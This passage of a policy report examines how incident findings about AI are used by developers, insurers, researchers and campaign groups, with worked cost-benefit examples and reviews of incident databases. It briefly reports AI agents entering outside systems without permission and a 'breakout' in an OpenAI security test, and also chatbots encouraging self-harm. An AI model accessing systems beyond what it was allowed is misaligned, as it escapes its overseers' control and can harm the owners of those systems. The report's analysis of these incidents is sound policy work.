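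One of the IPCC's practices that would transfer well to reports on AI incidents is grading the evidence. A panel could state with high confidence that agents with open internet access sometimes act on systems they were not meant to access, and estimate with low confidence how often this happens. Readers would then know that precautions are sensible even though the rate is uncertain.

The other is a number that organisations can turn into a target, as companies did with the 2018 report. AI safety has no agreed equivalent of a 45% cut by 2030. One possible measure is how many times per million runs agents enter an outside system without permission. Nobody publishes real figures, but if, for example, the industry's rate were 3 and one developer's were 9, that developer would know it was behind, and a large customer could write a maximum rate into its contract. A target like this could also tempt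 developers to look less hard for incidents, so monitoring and audits would need to be compulsory.

Under an arrangement closer to ENISA's, national authorities could collect incident reports and usage figures on the OECD's form, and a small international office could publish totals every three months. The scientific panels, which now have to take such evidence from newspapers and company blogs, could then assess those totals once a year.

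## How companies, researchers and civil society act on AI incident findings

Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk by itself, and that what a report should contain depends on how it will be used. An insurer could use a quarterly total of AI incidents to set prices, but an engineer trying to prevent one particular failure would learn almost nothing from it.

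### What each reader needs

Suppose a retailer's AI agent, which answers customers and issues refunds, starts paying people who never bought anything. (Something milder has already happened. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger.) Several kinds of reader could use a report of the retailer's failure:

| Reader | Main question | Possible action |
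|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | What caused it, and what would stop it? | Fix the fault or add a test for it |
| Another retailer with a similar agent | How often does this happen to retailers? | Decide whether to pay for a safeguard |
| Insurer | How often does it happen, and what does each case cost? | Set a price, require a safeguard or refuse cover |
| Researcher | Which other cases are comparable? | Look for shared causes |
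| Campaign group | Who lost out, and who is responsible? | Press the company or a lawmaker for change |

Developers learn the least from press coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites several critics who say that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help anyone avoid the same mistake. It also describes an exception, a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. That study was able to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture, because official investigators had published detailed reports on the crash.

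Insurers need data on losses from AI agents, but little exists yet. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an underwriting firm, most AI agent risk falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it nor charge for it (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing such insurance, assumes the size of losses because insurers have no systematic history of claims involving agents. It uses AI incident databases to identify kinds of harm, but not to estimate how often they occur.

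An insurer also has to know which model each customer uses. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If 100 insured retailers use the same model, one bad update could produce 100 claims in a week.

Two readers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same finding, and both can be right. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how often Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it:

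| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful or inadequate replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

From these estimates, a developer could fairly conclude that safeguards were improving, and a campaign group could fairly conclude that chatbots were failing more people than before. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

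### What a finding is worth to one firm

In this example, which uses invented numbers, another retailer with a similar agent can fund one of two safeguards next year, and both cost the same. Access controls would reduce the yearly chance of a $5 million data leak from 2% to 1%. A refund check, in which a person approves unusual payments, would reduce the yearly chance of losing $1 million to false refunds from 10% to 6%.

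The retailer can compare them by multiplying the reduction, the chance and the loss. It then reads a government report showing that the chance of false refunds is really 20%:

| Safeguard | Yearly saving before the report | Yearly saving after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 50% × 2% × $5 million = $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Refund check | 40% × 10% × $1 million = $40,000 | 40% × 20% × $1 million = $80,000 |

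Because of the report, the retailer buys the refund check, which saves $80,000 a year, instead of access controls, which would have saved $50,000. The finding is therefore worth $30,000 a year to the retailer, before subtracting the cost of reading the report and changing plans.

A finding has no value to a firm that would have made the same choice without it. In this example, the refund check is the better choice only if the chance of false refunds exceeds 12.5%, because 40% × 12.5% × $1 million is $50,000. A report estimating the chance at 12% would be more accurate than the retailer's guess, but the retailer would still buy the same safeguard. The report would also have no value if it arrived after the retailer had spent the year's budget, or if the retailer could afford both safeguards.

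If false refunds only seemed more common because more firms had started reporting them, the true chance might still be 10%, and switching because of the mistaken finding would cost the retailer $10,000 a year. But the retailer doesn't need to be certain that the finding is right. If the true chance is either 10% or 20%, it should switch as long as it thinks the higher figure has more than a one-in-four chance of being right, because the average is then above the break-even point of 12.5%.

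The retailer also has to decide whether to read such reports before it knows what they contain. Suppose it sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 20%, and otherwise expects about 6.7%, for an average of 10%. An accurate report would change its decision only if the figure were 20%, so reading it is worth a quarter of $30,000, or $7,500 a year, and the retailer shouldn't pay an analyst more than that to do it.

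This calculation gives a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as any other dollar. A small retailer that would go bankrupt from a $5 million leak might sensibly buy access controls even after reading the report.

### Who pays when others benefit

If 1,000 retailers were in the same position, the finding would be worth $30 million a year to them in total. But the retailer whose agent failed has to pay for the investigation and risk a lawsuit, while its competitors get most of the benefit. That retailer has little reason to publish, and no other retailer would pay more for the finding than its own $30,000 share of the benefit.

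Governments can fund this work through taxes, and industries can share the cost. Trout and colleagues call parts of it public goods, and want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with their customers' private ones. They also recommend that NIST, the US standards agency, run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like NASA's. Their best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. They credit the project with helping to cut deaths sharply, though medical equipment improved over the same period. Insurers might prefer to keep their claims data private for an advantage over rivals, but Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to fade soon because AI changes quickly.

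Sharing the cost doesn't help when the loss falls on people outside the firm. An employer whose screening tool wrongly rejects applicants may lose no money. Under the calculation used for the retailer, a report on wrongful rejections would then have no financial value to the employer, however much it mattered to the applicants. A law, a court or a large customer would have to make the employer bear some of the loss.

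US securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies made before and after each one. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The gap also appears within single companies. Before the incidents occurred, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The researchers couldn't observe what each incident cost, so some companies may have left out harms that did cost them money.

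### How people have used the civil society databases

Because governments publish so little about AI incidents, most research on them depends on databases that others run. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) collect mainly news reports. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents into MIT's risk categories. These projects depend on few people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions.

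Researchers are the best-documented users of AI incident findings. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one team that built a classification of privacy risks from 321 public incidents and another that classified system failures using 283.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used incidents to check what developers overlook. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections said nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest, and compared them with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database:

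| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. A developer could respond by adding a question about scams to its risk review. The finding is a good reason to check for misuse, but not to spend 22% of a safety budget on it, because the incidents come from the news and their shares don't measure how common each harm is. Many model cards also describe small, specialised models that would be of no use for fraud.

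Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the same database to study what happened after harm occurred, then read closely the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a response. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. (The paper also gives the total as 64, but 163 matches its statement that 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet that definition.) The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. In each case the company promised to improve but didn't explain what it had learned or would do differently.

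A company's response may also depend on the victim's status. When Microsoft's AI harmed an organisation, the company opened a formal investigation within a month, whereas people who had seen Tay's messages got the blog post. This comparison of two cases is only suggestive. The count of five also understates what companies did, because editors can tag only responses that become public.

Other uses are harder to measure. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that the database he founded has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers, but he doesn't say how he arrived at that number. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) describes the database's use in teaching. According to Richards and colleagues, students in a machine learning course gained a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency. Nobody seems to have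 studied who uses MIT's tracker.

Some tools show developers past incidents while they work. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that shows people designing an AI application news of related incidents and suggests possible harms. In a test, 14 people listed on average about four more harms with the tool than with an ordinary guide. Some of those harms were the tool's suggestions, which participants only had to select, and the test didn't cover whether anyone built a safer product. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks past incidents by how closely they match a product's technology, setting and users.

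The most useful survey comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who consulted 42 people working on AI risk between January and April 2026 and collected 44 questionnaires. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In banks and other financial firms, compliance teams shared news links informally. Of the 44 respondents, 42 said they would use trend estimates prepared by others if they could trust them. The paper reports that people found it hard to tell which harms were increasing, but its results as labelled show 23 of the 44 calling this easy, so the labels are probably reversed. The survey may overstate demand for trend estimates, because everyone surveyed already had an interest in AI risk and people who say they would use a service may not do so.

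### What changed after published incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest record of what people did after AI incidents. The researchers had a language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases and extract any response by anyone. It found a response in 6,902 of them. Depending on the database, someone had reportedly restricted or switched off a system or feature in 20–25% of the entries they then classified, and courts, police or regulators had reportedly acted in 34–45%. The researchers didn't check whether anyone carried out these actions or whether the actions worked. News articles also cover lawsuits more readily than quiet engineering fixes.

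OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT are the best-measured example of a developer changing its practice. In 2025, after criticism of how ChatGPT treated people in distress, OpenAI changed its answers to personal questions and added reminders to take breaks. It introduced parental controls after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it that August. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that its default model replied as intended in about 40% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, and in about 92% from October. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The company also released a new model in August, which might have done better even without the criticism.

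Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy following a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and regulators' questions, so both publicity and the threat of enforcement played a part.

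Campaigners had a clear success in New Jersey. In 2023, AI-generated fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield circulated among students. Richards and colleagues describe how parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded that the school teach students about the misuse of AI. The school, the police and the local council responded. In April 2025 the state made it a crime to create and share deceptive deepfakes for unlawful purposes, after one of the students campaigned for the change. The families learned of the harm without an incident database, but national press coverage helped them reach lawmakers.

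According to McGregor, the OECD built its common reporting framework partly on the AI Incident Database, and the framework then prompted work at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. This changed how organisations describe incidents, and any effect on safety would come later.

Among developers, the clearest case of companies acting on somebody else's incident is still the search for similar breakouts after OpenAI's security test became known. There is less evidence for organisations that only use AI. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but they were responding to their own mistakes. No public account describes a hospital, bank or retailer that changed its AI system in 2025 or 2026 because it had read about another organisation's failure. Some probably did, but few would announce it.

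Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Trout and colleagues attribute this to risk that insurers hadn't priced, and don't trace it to a particular published incident.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether incidents changed what companies told investors. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its description of the risk in a way that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. However, a company can fix a product without revising its annual report. The researchers also describe three changes by companies: Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after a crash in 2023, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They credit regulators, courts or the press for these changes, not the companies' own filings.

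Many other claims are about what people would do with better information. Financial firms told Mengesha and colleagues that figures for their own sector would strengthen the case for security reviews, and civil society groups said that proof of rising harm would make them more persuasive. Both claims are plausible. McGregor is more cautious about companies because of the risk of lawsuits, and advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. That could make one company's product safer, but other companies would not learn from the incidents.

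### Organisations without staff to read reports

Small organisations have less reason to read incident reports, because a report takes them as long to read as it takes a large organisation and they have less to lose. If a shop's possible losses were a tenth of the retailer's, reading the report would be worth $750 a year to it instead of $7,500. Even if a manager's time cost only $50 an hour, 15 hours of reading a year, or a little over an hour a month, would use that up. It is therefore reasonable for many small organisations to ignore incident reports.

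The campaign groups that Mengesha and colleagues interviewed were among the most interested in better incident data and the most short-staffed. With the researchers' method, answering one question, such as whether a particular harm is increasing, takes one to two hours. Of the 44 people who completed the questionnaire, 35 said they would have time, but most of them worked on AI risk professionally and none worked in healthcare, so someone like a clinic's office manager might answer differently.

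One organisation could read the reports and pass on the findings, which would take less work than having everyone read them. Makers of security products already do this with CISA's list of exploited flaws. The supplier of the shop's agent could switch on a refund check for every customer, and an insurer could ask for that check when the shop renews its policy. For campaign groups, a university or a larger charity could maintain a public page of trends. The people surveyed said they would trust such a page only if it described its method and the gaps in its data.

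None of this helps an organisation that knows what to do but lacks the resources to do it, such as a clinic with nobody free to check the messages its AI agent sends to patients. The clinic could look for a supplier whose price includes the checks.
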